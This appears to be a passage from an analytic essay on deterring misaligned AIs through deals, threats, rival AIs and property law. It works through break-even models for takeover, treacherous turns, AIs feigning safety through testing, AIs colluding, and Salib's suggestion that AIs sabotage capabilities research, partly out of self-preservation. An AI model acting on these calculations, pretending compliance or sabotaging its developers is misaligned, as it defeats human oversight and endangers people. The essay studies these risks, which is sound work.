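Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) belongs to a series of posts that also contains a small model of when a deal would change an AI's behaviour. In the model, an AI wants exactly seventeen tungsten cubes to be on the moon on Christmas Day 2100. Humans promise to put them there if the AI works safely and usefully from 2026 to 2030 and passes an inspection in 2099.

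Let t be the chance, as the AI sees it, that humans will reward an AI that passes. Let τ be the chance that an attempted takeover succeeds, d the chance that humans detect a failed attempt, and f the chance that they wrongly fail an AI that behaved well. If whoever is in control can certainly build the cubes, and if we ignore the possibility of a war that ruins both sides, the AI's chances of getting them are

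comply: t(1 − f)

defy: τ + t(1 − τ)(1 − d).

The last term covers an AI that tries to take over, fails, goes undetected and still collects its reward. Setting the two lines equal gives the minimum trust needed to make compliance worthwhile.

| Takeover succeeds | Failed attempt detected | Good AI wrongly failed | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 56% |
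| 95% | 90% | 5% | No promise is enough |
| 10% | 40% | 50% | A promise makes defiance more attractive |

A weak AI does not need much trust if the inspection is good, which supports making deals early. The last row shows how careless inspections can backfire. If a well-behaved AI is less likely to pass than one that tried to take over and failed, a more believable reward gives the AI more reason to try to take over.

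The full model also allows for AIs that are reluctant to break a fair deal they have accepted, even when breaking it would benefit them. Language models might have this reluctance because developers train them on human writing, in which people often feel bound by their promises, and then train them further to be honest. The model adds the reluctance to the calculated advantage of complying, and gives the calculation more weight the harder the AI optimises for its goal. The reluctance would therefore matter least in the ruthless AIs that people most want to restrain. Nobody has measured how strong it is.

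### Whether the AI would believe the offer

An AI has unusually good reasons to doubt what it is told. Its developer controls what it reads and can make it believe a falsehood by training it on thousands of invented documents. An offer of payment might be a test, and an AI that responded by admitting to hidden goals might be retrained instead of paid. By default, the AI would also forget the negotiation, while the developer would have a record of it.

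*A taxonomy of barriers* nevertheless argues that a capable enough AI could recognise a real offer. To be good at AI research, an AI must know a lot about how well such deceptions work. It could then judge whether faking the evidence for an offer would have taken more resources than providing the reward. The essay acknowledges that this is not foolproof, because humans could also tamper with the AI's own experiments, and that developers can corrupt every source of information current AIs have.

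Many safety tests work only if the AI believes a false story, but the better developers get at telling such stories, the more reason AIs have to doubt true ones. Redwood Research suggests that developers could reserve a marker that only they can insert into a prompt, and never lie when it is present. They could still run deceptive tests without the marker. But the AI would have to believe that developers follow this rule, and a developer under pressure might break it.

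Even an AI that believed the offer might not expect to keep the money. Without the contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, a later manager or government could take back what a developer had set aside. The foundation is meant to reduce this risk, since the AI would rely more on the trustees than on the company. Another scheme would rely on promises from individuals the AI considered honest. A company also has no authority to promise a share of resources that belong to future generations.

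*A taxonomy of barriers* and Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* both suggest that rewards are more promising when humans can deliver them soon. An AI can verify a reward it has already received, and humans cannot easily take back computing time it has already used. But far-sighted AIs, which have the most reason to seize power, may want rewards that nobody can deliver soon.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

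Developers can promise to keep an AI's weights and start honouring that promise immediately, and storage is inexpensive. Keeping the weights also makes other promises possible, since nobody can reward or examine a model that no longer exists. Redwood Research's foundation might have to make sure that a company stored the weights and records of what the AI had done.

In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of every model it had publicly released or used heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences about future models, but it did not promise to act on them. In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the commitment to preserve weights in a document describing Claude's intended character, with an exception for extreme cases such as a legal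 requirement.

A model that cares about its own survival has less reason to resist retirement if its developer stores its weights. But the developer may never run it again, and a model that wants to achieve something in the next few years gains little from being stored. The developer might also go bankrupt or change its mind, and the model cannot check that its weights still exist.

### The case against threats

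Carlsmith favours making cooperation more rewarding for AIs and has argued against threatening them, partly on moral grounds. AIs' interests may matter for their own sake. Humans create AIs, shape what they want and control what they can do, usually without offering them any way out, and he finds this troubling even without punishments. He thinks any punishment of AIs should at least meet the standards we set for punishing people, so that it is limited, humane and proportionate, even where harsher punishment would deter better.

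Carlsmith's other objection to threats is practical. Carrying out a threat harms another party at a point when doing so may achieve nothing else. He thinks powerful agents doing this to each other is close to the worst way the future could go. If humans use threats first, they help make threats normal, and they may later face AIs much stronger than themselves. An AI might also adopt a policy of ignoring threats, as some governments refuse to negotiate with terrorists. Humans would then have to carry out the threat for nothing or reveal that they were bluffing.

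The best reply is that shutting down an AI that attacks people protects them, so it is not pointless harm. They would have reason to do it even if they had never threatened to, and announcing it in advance only tells the AI the truth. Such a threat is also easy to believe. Baliga and Sjöström describe a model in which a defender would normally prefer to give way to a small demand, but knows that only a very aggressive opponent would dare to make one. If the opponent makes the demand, the defender can therefore infer that war is coming anyway, and does better to fight at once, before the opponent grows stronger. Similarly, if an AI broke into one forbidden system, people might conclude that they had to shut it down, even if the break-in did little damage.

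Relying on offers alone also has a drawback. If humans offer AIs more the more harm they could do, an AI gains by becoming more dangerous, or by seeming so. Ethelred's payments gave the Danes the same incentive.

This reply justifies warning an AI that people will stop it if it attacks them, but not threatening it with something worse than shutdown, such as suffering or the deliberate destruction of whatever it values. In the first table of break-even chances, such a punishment raised the figure from 40% to 70%, so people who feared an AI would be tempted to use that punishment. Carlsmith's objections apply fully to it.

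In some cases between these, it is hard to say what counts as a threat. A developer might preserve every retired model except those that had attacked people, and deletion would look like a punishment. Another might delete every retired model except those that had behaved well, and preservation would look like a reward. If every model had either behaved well or attacked people, both developers would preserve and delete the same models.

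## AIs that restrain each other

People may one day be too slow to notice what a powerful AI is doing and too weak to punish it. Other AIs of similar strength might be able to do both, so some writers expect that fear of them would keep an AI from harming humans. Those other AIs would need a reason to step in. Either humans would reward them for doing so, or they would see that letting an AI rob humans puts them in danger too.

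### Rewarding AIs for exposing each other

In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), the physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin argues for rewarding AIs that expose each other. He says that only accountability has ever curbed kings, feudal lords and thieves, and that it comes from making powerful rivals check each other, as opposing lawyers do in court. He expects that only AIs will soon be fast enough to catch other AIs cheating, so he wants them to compete to do it. The watchers would get cleverer along with the AIs they watched, and people would not have to list every forbidden act in advance.

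Brin thinks AIs cannot restrain each other if they take the forms people usually imagine. AIs under the tight control of a company or government are not free to act as rivals, a program that spreads endless copies of itself has no clear boundaries, and a single merged AI has no rivals. He therefore wants AIs to be separate individuals of roughly equal strength, each with a registered name and a physical home.

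An AI can be punished only if it has a lasting identity. Suppose a program empties a hospital's bank account and deletes itself after running for six minutes. If it was one of 10,000 copies, a court could punish one of the others, which would hardly affect the rest, or punish them all, in which case behaving well would not protect a copy from punishment. An AI that can change its name can also escape a bad record. Rewards require a lasting identity too, because an informer must still exist to collect them.

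A clever AI could forge a registration number, so a number alone would not be enough. Brin considers recording identities on a blockchain, a shared ledger designed so that nobody can secretly alter it, but notes that its security depends on theories that AIs might surpass. He prefers to require each highly capable AI to keep a "Soul Kernel" in a particular piece of computer memory, though it could do most of its work elsewhere. Anyone dealing with the AI could query the kernel to check its identity. A less capable AI would need a registered AI to vouch for it.

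People, companies and other AIs would enforce the scheme by refusing to do business with any AI that failed the check. Brin expects these refusals to spread faster than a parliament could pass laws. An AI that lost its kernel, through a court case or because the computer's owner disowned it, would have to find another trusted host, offer a revised version of itself or live as an outlaw. An AI that exposed wrongdoing might earn memory, processing power or access to physical resources. Later that year, *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023) proposed rewarding AIs that grow and behave well by letting them reproduce by splitting into smaller AIs, which would also keep the competitors similar in size.

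Rewards have the advantage that they need only exceed one conspirator's expected share of what the group takes. Suppose ten AIs could seize human property worth 100, with an 80% chance of success if nobody informs. Each can expect 8, so a reward of 9 would tempt any of them to inform, provided that informing stops the plot and the others cannot take revenge. Three conspirators could expect about 27 each, so they would need a larger reward. Bigger plots are also harder to keep secret. If each of fifty members is independently 95% likely to stay silent, the chance that they all do is about 8%. But if they are copies of one model and think alike, that chance stays close to 95%.

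Rewarding AIs for accusing each other also rewards false accusations. People who cannot follow what AIs are doing could not check the evidence themselves and would have to ask other AIs, which might be rivals of the accused.

The kernel identifies only AIs that want to be trusted, but an AI does not need its victim's trust to steal. It could keep a respectable registered identity and commit its crimes through unregistered copies. Rivals would have a reason to trace those copies, and might succeed as long as law-abiding AIs had far more computing power than the criminal ones.

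A reader of Brin's blog objected that rivalry among AIs would produce an arms race and need laws to regulate it. Brin agreed that competition needs rules and referees, and accepted that some AIs would certainly try to cheat. He had declined to design the courts himself, and ended his WIRED essay by admitting, "I don't know that it will work."

### Laws that AIs need for themselves

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Guive cites, argued in 2009 that AIs might protect humans without anyone paying them to. He compared a future with robots to a country one might retire to. A retiree with savings does not need the locals to share his values, or even to want his skills, but he needs them not to rob him. Hanson thought people should want the first capable robots to be law-abiding trading partners. Once robots could do everything better, people could live on what they owned, as long as the robots kept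 peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves. He concluded that good law matters more than giving robots the right values.

The argument depends on the AIs applying the same law to humans and to each other. An AI might reason that it could use the land under someone's house better than the owner does, and that taking it would be easy. If it were the only powerful AI, nothing would stop it. But if there are many AIs, and none is stronger than all the others combined, law is roughly a promise by everyone to side with the victim, so even a strong robber faces a stronger alliance. An AI that wanted to exclude humans from this protection would have to recruit most of the others, and any of them might report it. They would also wonder who would be robbed next, since each successful robbery makes another easier to organise and leaves fewer owners to share the risk.

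By this reasoning, humans need only enough strong AIs that want the law to survive, even if humans are weak and the AIs are not kind. Alaskans similarly rely on other Americans who want their own property to be safe.

Guive cites Soviet Russia as evidence of what happens when property is insecure. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took crops from peasants and banned private trade. The economy collapsed, and Lenin soon retreated from these policies. Guive also cites Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler but began to dissent when the regime turned against Christians of Jewish ancestry, including some in his own congregation.

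A simple example shows how much risk of retaliation it takes to protect humans. Suppose all property is worth 100, humans own 10, and ten equally strong AIs own 9 each. If the AIs took the human share and divided it equally, each would have 10. If each then ran a risk x of losing everything to the other AIs, it would have 10(1 − x) on average, so it would gain only if x were below 10%. If humans owned just 1, x would have to be below 1%. Humans are therefore safer when they own a small share, because AIs then gain little by disrupting a system that protects their own, much larger holdings. General disorder would also deter robbery. If robbing humans who owned 10 made everyone's property worth 10% less, each AI would end up with the 9 it started with.

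### Ten AIs and a line that all can see

The ten AIs have an obvious way to avoid this risk. They could announce that from the first of next month the courts will ignore claims made by humans, that each AI will receive a tenth of what humans own, and that every contract between AIs remains valid. The AIs have no reason to quarrel over equal shares, and because they can easily tell who is human, none needs to fear that the others will classify it as human next year. The risk x is then close to zero, so taking even the last 1% is worthwhile.

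Human governments have seized one group's property without making every owner feel unsafe. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed England's monasteries and took their land, much of which the crown then sold to nobles and gentry. The buyers still considered land safe to own. The closures gave other religious foundations reason to worry, but landowners had much less. When the crown seized property again in 1547, it took the chantries, which were endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead. Even when Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s, the Church had to let the buyers keep the monasteries' land. The Bolshevik example supports Guive's argument less than he needs it to, because the Bolsheviks attacked nearly everyone's property.

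Guive recognises the danger and lists three alternatives to the present system: one in which only AIs have property rights, one in which only AIs with superhuman skill at coordination have rights, and one in which a single superintelligence owns everything. The argument from property works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by changing to any of these.

He replies that the world contains countless natural dividing lines and that most never lead to war. He sees no special reason for a conflict to set AIs against humans rather than one mixed group against another, such as two companies that each employ both. He expects AIs to develop gradually, with uneven abilities, inside organisations that also contain people. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but the two respect each other's property. If AIs differed widely in skill, a rule that protected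 only the most skilful would also worry those just above the cutoff.

Guive argues that denying AIs rights would divide them from humans. Slaves who rebelled often killed free people indiscriminately, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French. Guive would therefore let AIs earn wages and own property under the same law as everyone else. Even an AI that only wanted paperclips could then work, invest and buy them. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's case for similar rights, Guive's does not rely on AIs wanting human labour. He adds that letting AIs keep their wages would have a commercial benefit, because companies would have to build AIs that wanted to repay the cost of creating them.

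AIs and humans should be subject to the same laws and courts. But humans remain easy to distinguish from AIs, however much AIs differ from one another. The protection that shared laws give humans depends on whether AIs would lose by excluding them. An AI that has lent money to people, or sells to them, loses when they become poor, but an AI that owns half of a company gains if the law cancels the human half.

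Suggesting the change would still be dangerous for any one AI, especially if Brin's rewards encouraged the others to report it. But the AIs would not need to conspire if they all expected the law to stop protecting humans. A lost war or a single court ruling might create that expectation. AIs could also exclude people gradually and legally, so that no one could say exactly when the robbery began. A tax of 3% a year that fell only on human property would halve it in about 23 years.

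### How much a predator would leave

One possible restraint on an AI is the fear that other AIs will rob it next. Thompson (2025), an economist at the University of Mississippi, asks in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* how a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare would treat people if it wanted what they produced. In his example, an AI needs zinc that humans own and can either buy it or steal it.

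Thompson begins with a government strong enough to punish theft. If humans would lose less by punishing the AI than by being robbed, they will punish it, and the AI, which can predict this, buys its zinc instead of stealing it. Otherwise they won't carry out the threat, and the AI steals. He then supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish and looks for other restraints.

One is competition. If several superintelligences each control a different area, people who lose everything can move some of their production to a rival. The local AI may then prefer to "skim", taking little enough that they stay. Let S be what it gets by stealing everything now, s what it can take in each later period once people have left, and T what it gets each period by skimming. If δ is the value it puts on the next period relative to this one, stealing and skimming are worth

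steal: S + δs / (1 − δ)

skim: T / (1 − δ).

So the AI skims if

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

Suppose that people make 100 units of zinc a year. The AI can take all of it once and 10 a year afterwards, or skim 40 every year. It skims if it values next year's zinc at least two-thirds (60/90) as much as this year's, and people then keep 60 a year. How much they keep depends on how much a rival AI would take and how hard it is to move to it. If the rival takes 30 and moving loses people the equivalent of another 10 a year, they will put up with losing 40 but not much more. Thompson assumes that a rival would take less from people than an AI that was stealing everything, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is kinder.

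Another restraint applies to an AI with no rivals. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler who expects to stay has an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' output. If he takes everything this year, they will have no reason to produce much next year, so he does better by taxing them. The formula is the same, but people who cannot leave will put up with a higher tax. If they would keep working until the AI took 70, leaving them 30 instead of 60, the AI would need to value next year's zinc only a third as much as this year's (30/90). It might even commit to a fixed tax if people then produced enough extra zinc to make up for what it gave up.

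Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But patience protects people only while they are the best use of the resources they live on. If the AI could replace them with robots and get 60 a year from the same land, it would get 100 in the first year and 60 in every later year, which is better than 40 a year however patient the AI is. Thompson replies that humans would keep a comparative advantage, but as with Salib and Goldstein's workers, that makes people worth employing only if they produce more than their land and energy would without them.

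The last restraint applies to an AI that deals with humans only once and so has no stake in their future. It cannot steal zinc that people have not made, and if they make only what they need to live on, robbing them is hardly worth the effort. An AI that wants more zinc then has to pay in advance. Suppose it gains 10 from buying zinc and 8 from ignoring people and spending its effort elsewhere. It will pay in advance if it values a gain in the next period at 80% or more of the same gain now. Otherwise it ignores them, and they live at subsistence.

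This case depends on some generous assumptions. People already own mines, factories and cities, and an AI with one chance to rob them could take those without waiting for anyone to produce anything. Thompson's humans also always deliver what they have been paid for, because they would lose some of their remaining zinc by breaking the promise and the model doesn't count the work itself as a loss. If it did, they might keep the advance and make nothing, and the AI, expecting this, would not have paid.

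| Restraint | What humans are left with | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment by a government | Everything, and a fair price for what they sell | An AI too strong to punish |
| Rival superintelligences | What remains after skimming | Collusion, or people being unable to move |
| A lasting interest in human output | Enough to keep them producing | Machines that use the same resources better |
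| Refusal to produce without advance payment | A fair price if the AI pays, subsistence if it ignores them | Theft of existing wealth, or forced labour |

Thompson writes that human welfare gets worse at each step, but by his own ranking of payoffs, humans whom the AI pays in advance do better than humans whom it taxes. More importantly, he thinks an AI would avoid the catastrophe of total robbery, yet his model allows other outcomes that most people would also call catastrophic. He treats slavery as a form of encompassing interest, in which a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if they raised output, and would avoid torture that lowered it. A self-interested owner might therefore keep people alive but not free, and would have no reason to support those too old or ill to produce more than they consume.

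### Collusion and crossfire

Rival superintelligences protect people only if they compete rather than collude. Suppose ten of them each rule a tenth of humanity and all agree to take 70% of what people produce. If total output is 100, each gets 7. One that secretly cut its rate to 60% might attract everybody and collect 60, so each has a strong reason to break the agreement. Cartels often fail for this reason. But AIs that could watch each other closely might see the first migrants leave and could agree to send them back.

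Defenders of these arguments disagree about how easily AIs would collude. Guive thinks they would coordinate better than people but far from perfectly. They would still have secrets and find it hard to bind their future selves, the two obstacles to agreement that Fearon described. Reading another AI's program might not help, because a neural network is hard to understand even for the AI that runs on it. AIs could jointly build a "treaty bot", another AI that would enforce an agreement, but one party might hide a back door in it, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect it.

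Salib (2024) is more confident that AIs could cooperate. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, he suggests that AIs might reveal their plans by showing each other their code, that exact copies could partly predict each other, and that there might at first be very few AIs capable of the relevant work. If he is right, Guive's argument is weaker, because AIs that trust each other completely do not need property rights to avoid conflict.

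AIs that do not collude might fight each other. Having more AIs may make it harder for them to agree to rob humans, but it also creates more opportunities for war. Ten AIs form 45 pairs. If each pair has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious conflict each year, the chance of at least one within 20 years is 59%, compared with 2% for two AIs.

People would be poorly protected in such a war. An AI that feared retaliation would avoid attacking its rival's data centres for as long as it could, but nobody would retaliate if it attacked a power station the rival was using and a city lost its water supply as a result. Law helps if the AIs bound by it treat damage to bystanders as an offence, but mutual fear alone gives them no reason to do so.

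Thompson considers an AI that wants nothing from humans but harms them as a by-product of its work, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that the worse the harm was, the harder they would try to find a way to do so. But they could not offer enough if, for example, polluting was worth 500 to the AI and everything they owned was worth 100. An AI that learned that people would pay might also threaten harm it had no other reason to cause.

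### An AI that fears its own successor

All of these restraints weaken if one AI becomes much stronger than the rest. People usually expect that an AI able to improve itself would do so repeatedly until nothing could control it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold this view in *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reason that you can probably get more of whatever you want by making yourself smarter.

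Salib argues that such an AI would often have good reason to stay as it is. People fear a more capable AI because it might have different goals from theirs and get rid of them, and an AI should fear a more capable successor for the same reason. In one of his examples, an AI that makes paperclips builds a stronger one to collect steel. The new AI begins to dismantle the hardware the old one runs on, and when the old AI tries to stop it, the new one destroys it.

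Giving the successor the same goal may not solve the problem, because an AI may learn during training to value something that merely accompanied the reward. Salib describes an AI whose trainers rewarded it for opening chests, which required keys. There were always fewer keys than chests during training, so it learned to collect every key it could. In a later test with twice as many keys as chests, it went on collecting keys it had no use for. An AI rewarded for making paperclips by bending wire might come to value bending itself. If its successor learned to cast paperclips in moulds, and valued casting, the old AI would regard it as a failure. The same applies to an AI that retrains itself, since the retrained version would not want the old goals back.

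Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AIs acquire three abilities: recognising this danger, improving AI, and making a successor share their goals (alignment). An AI that learned alignment first could improve itself without this risk. But Salib considers recognising the danger easiest, since most people can understand it, while only a few can improve the best AIs and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that, at least if AIs get to decide, progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, giving people a chance to solve alignment first. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* reaches a stronger conclusion from similar premises, that runaway self-improvement by a misaligned AI is very unlikely if alignment is much harder than building an agent.

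The argument assumes that an AI cares about what happens after it has been replaced. One that only wants to finish today's task has no reason to worry about its successor's goals. An AI might also improve itself in ways that hardly threaten its goals, such as adding faster chips, using better tools or running temporary copies it deletes after each job. Salib accepts that better hardware would be relatively low-risk, but says such upgrades would be limited and easier for people to notice. He also says that large numbers of copies might act in ways none of them intended. Even so, a series of fairly safe steps could take an AI well beyond human ability, and might make it good enough at alignment to risk larger steps.

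Whether an AI should risk improving itself also depends on what it would lose by waiting. Suppose it values a successor with the right goals at 100, a successor with the wrong goals at 0, and waiting at 40. It should improve itself only if it has more than a 40% chance of getting the goals right. If its developer is about to replace it, waiting may be worth only 5, and a 6% chance is enough. A threatened AI therefore has more reason to gamble on a successor, just as it has more reason to attack.

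Competition also makes restraint harder. If 100 AIs could improve themselves and each was independently 99% likely to refrain, the chance that all of them would is about 37%. An AI that expects another to go ahead may do better to go first. A company that wants help with AI research will also retrain or discard a model that refuses. Salib's evidence about models stops with GPT-4, which could explain the danger but was not yet very good at machine learning research, so the evidence does not show what AIs with both abilities do. Manheim observes in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* that AI companies plan to have AIs do the main work of building their successors. He hopes that the AIs will refuse, and that they may be able to coordinate where people cannot.

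Salib goes further and suggests that AIs might stop people from building stronger ones by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. He sees this as a way AIs might save humanity from itself. But AIs would also have a selfish reason to do it, because people tend to stop running old models when they have better ones. A laboratory that discovered the sabotage could not easily tell which motive was behind it. The laboratory might also have been trying to build a safer model.

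## A superintelligence that nobody could punish

A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task that matters, might become so much stronger than all other AIs that neither they nor people could punish it. In the break-even calculation, its chance of winning would be close to 100%, so the penalty for a failed attack would hardly affect its choice. But it would probably have been weaker earlier, when people could still have demanded a promise from it.

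### Promises made while weak

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that is indifferent to what people want but that people could still shut down. People offer to let it grow into a superintelligence if it promises to spend a good share of the universe's resources on a future they would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to break this promise once it is superintelligent, because it will have neither a sense of honour nor a practical reason to keep its word.

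Humans sometimes keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them. The usual explanation is that a good reputation pays off over a lifetime, and that evolution could more easily give people a general distaste for cheating than a tendency to cheat only when it was safe. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would give an AI the same general distaste. They accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people, but they expect that a superintelligence would not. They cautiously compare it to an adult who doesn't feel bound by what he promised at age four.

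That part of the argument is a forecast about minds nobody has seen, and the reluctance to break deals in Nardo's model might last longer than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. The practical part is stronger. Fear of retaliation keeps people honest when they expect to deal with each other again. If two players know they will meet exactly ten times, neither has to fear retaliation in the tenth round. A superintelligence that no longer needs people is in the same position, as Yudkowsky and Soares think the European powers were when they broke their treaties with Native Americans.

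A shared enemy would not solve the problem. Suppose a reckless developer is two months away from a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and a more careful laboratory's AI. The laboratory and its AI would both gain from a deal, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow for the sake of argument that the AI could bind itself to one. But the laboratory could not tell whether the AI had. The AI might be lying, or sincerely mistaken about what it would want later. It could offer tools for inspecting its mind, but the laboratory could not know whether they worked.

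### Used cars and readable minds

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the laboratory to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. If he cannot tell which cars work, he should buy only if more than 80% of them do. If 60% do, a car is worth $6,000 to him on average, so he doesn't buy and the honest sellers lose a sale.

An ordinary buyer does even worse if sellers can tell how much he knows about cars. A seller might then offer good cars to mechanics and broken ones to everybody else, so a good record with mechanics would give the ordinary buyer no reason to trust the seller. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would probably treat humans the same way. It might keep its promises to anyone who could predict whether it would keep them, and break its promises to humans, who couldn't.

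Agents that can read each other's reasoning can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma that lasts one round. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, studied programs that see each other's code before they play. In MIRI's version, two prisoners each serve two years if both stay silent and three if both inform. If only one informs, he serves one year and the other serves four. One program, FairBot, stays silent if and only if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will stay silent too.

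A program that informs on FairBot therefore cannot get the one-year sentence. FairBot will find no proof that the program will stay silent, so it will inform too, and both will serve three years. If FairBot can prove that the program will stay silent, both will serve two. MIRI proved that two FairBots always stay silent when paired with each other, even if they are written in different programming languages.

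This method works only if people's decision to release an AI depends on what the AI will actually do later. If they would have released it anyway, it gains nothing by keeping its word. They would need to predict from the young AI how it will reason once it is a mature superintelligence, which is much harder than checking whether it is sincere now. Better tools for reading neural networks could help, but nobody is close to being able to make such a prediction.

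The argument applies only to promises the AI must keep after it has become too strong to punish. It doesn't rule out paying a weaker AI for help it gives now, as Redwood Research proposed. Yudkowsky and Soares also oppose cheating AIs, and object even to users who promised ChatGPT $2,000 for a better answer and never meant to pay.

### The treacherous turn

Fear can make an AI behave well for years without changing what it will eventually do. If its break-even chance is 40%, as in the first example, it does not attack while it thinks its chance of winning is 10%. Once it thinks that chance is 95%, it attacks, even though its goals have not changed and nobody has provoked it.

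Bostrom called this the treacherous turn in a passage of *Superintelligence* that also appears separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In his story, driverless cars and military robots cause fewer accidents as they get smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a closed environment. It behaves better the smarter it gets, so they let it out, with disastrous results. The earlier conclusion was true of machines that did harm through stupidity, but this AI behaved well because it was still too weak to do anything else.

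The Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* describes two thresholds that such an AI might cross. One is the point where it can take what it wants by force and no longer needs to trade. The other, which it might reach much earlier, is the point where it can resist being shut down or given new goals, so it no longer needs to seem friendly. If it could survive a failed attack by hiding, it might even attack while it was still likely to lose.

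An AI may also keep behaving well after an attack has become worthwhile. If it has a 50% chance of winning now and expects a 95% chance next year, waiting is the better choice unless it thinks the chance that people will shut it down first is above about 47%. So good behaviour does not show that the AI thinks it would lose.

Good behaviour can only partly show that an AI is safe. Suppose that before any tests, people think an AI is 60% likely to be safe, 30% likely to be openly dangerous and 10% likely to be dangerous but pretending to be safe. An openly dangerous AI fails each test half the time, while a pretender never fails. After ten passes, people can practically rule out that the AI is openly dangerous, and their confidence that it is safe rises to about 86%. A thousand more passes would leave it at about 86%, because a safe AI and a pretender would both pass every test.

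By this reasoning, no record of good behaviour could ever clear an AI, so people could suspect every AI forever, including those they already use. But perfect pretence is hard, because an AI would have to start hiding its aims before it was good at hiding anything. An overconfident AI might also attack too early and warn everyone. Developers can also examine an AI's internal workings, which may be harder to fake than its behaviour. Evidence of this sort could lower the 10%, but more of the same tests could not.

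An AI could make a treacherous turn without having waited to become strong. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and earns money until it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve this more reliably. It might have had no hostile plan before then. He also describes an AI that malfunctions in a way that reassures people about their next design and lets them shut it down, because it expects the next AI to share its goals. Willingness to accept shutdown is therefore also weak evidence of safety.

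Postponing harm is still valuable if people use the time. They could find out what the AI wants, or stop making it stronger while its chance of winning is still 10%. If they keep improving it, deterrence will fail once its chance of winning is high enough.

### When it pays to ignore threats

Even an AI that people could hurt might refuse to respond to threats. Suppose a blackmailer knows a secret that would cost his victim $1 million if it came out and would also get the blackmailer in trouble. He sends the victim a letter demanding $1,000 to keep quiet. Once the letter has arrived, paying looks like the obvious choice. But if the blackmailer is good at predicting people and writes only to those who will pay, someone who never pays receives no letters.

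Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed as an alternative to standard theories of rational choice, recommends refusing to pay. An agent following the theory chooses as if it were setting the result of its decision process everywhere that process occurs, including in the minds of those who predict it. In a review, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz traces the theory to the idea that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it turns out well for the agent. The obvious objection is that a victim who already has the letter loses $999,000 more by refusing than by paying, and no policy can change the fact that the letter came.

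Whether the policy pays depends on how often it prevents threats. Let a be the chance that an agent known to give in will receive a threat, and b the chance for an agent known to refuse. If giving in costs D and the threatened harm costs H, refusing is the better policy when

bH < aD.

In the blackmail case, D is $1,000 and H is $1 million. Suppose people who pay always get a letter, and so always lose $1,000. Refusing is then better only if people who refuse get a letter less than 0.1% of the time. Refusers lose $900 on average if they get one 0.09% of the time, but $10,000 if they get one 1% of the time. A policy of ignoring threats is therefore best against someone who predicts well and would lose by carrying out the threat.

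The threat to shut down an AI that attacks people does not fit this description, because people would shut it down to protect themselves whatever its policy on threats.

Even if people could not shut down a superintelligence, they might threaten to wreck the power stations and chip factories it wanted to take over. Carrying out the threat would be ruinous for them, so the AI might reasonably expect them not to try it against an opponent that never gave in. But people who expected to die anyway would have nothing to lose by wrecking everything. Ignoring the threat would therefore benefit the AI only if it left people something they wanted to keep.

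An agent can yield to most threats and still give others reason not to threaten it. Suppose someone would get 2 from a fair bargain, 5 from a threat that works, and −100 from a threat that fails and that he then carries out. If his target yields 97% of the time, he can expect 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85 from a threat, so he does better to offer the fair bargain. Even if he made the threat, the target would suffer the harm only 3% of the time. An AI that reasoned like this would be hard to exploit, though people could still make fair deals with it.

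### Living alongside stronger species

Examples from nature give some hope that the strong will leave the weak alone even when they don't fear them. Humans are far more powerful than bees but protect them because crops need pollinators. Humans could probably wipe out many jellyfish, but it is easier to swim somewhere else. They never think about most plankton. In Ethiopia, wolves wander among gelada monkeys without eating the monkeys' young, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents.

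In one version of this argument, greater ability makes peaceful options easier as well as violent ones. People might gladly hire ants to inspect narrow pipes if they could explain the job to them. A superintelligence could explain jobs to people, and could also find ways to work around people that no human would think of. On this view, its greater ability gives no reason to expect catastrophe more often than it occurs between existing species.

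But greater ability also makes the weak easier to replace. Bees are useful to farmers only until something else pollinates crops more cheaply, and an AI that could hire people to inspect pipes could probably build a machine that did it for less. The natural record also makes coexistence look safer than it is, because most pairs of species want different things, and the losers of past conflicts are extinct and don't get counted. People hunted New Zealand's moa, a large flightless bird, to extinction within about two centuries of arriving. They have also destroyed many rainforest species by using the land, without wishing them harm. Coexistence is therefore a reasonable hope if the AI wants little that people need, but unlikely if it wants unlimited land and energy.

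### Whether sparing humans is cheap

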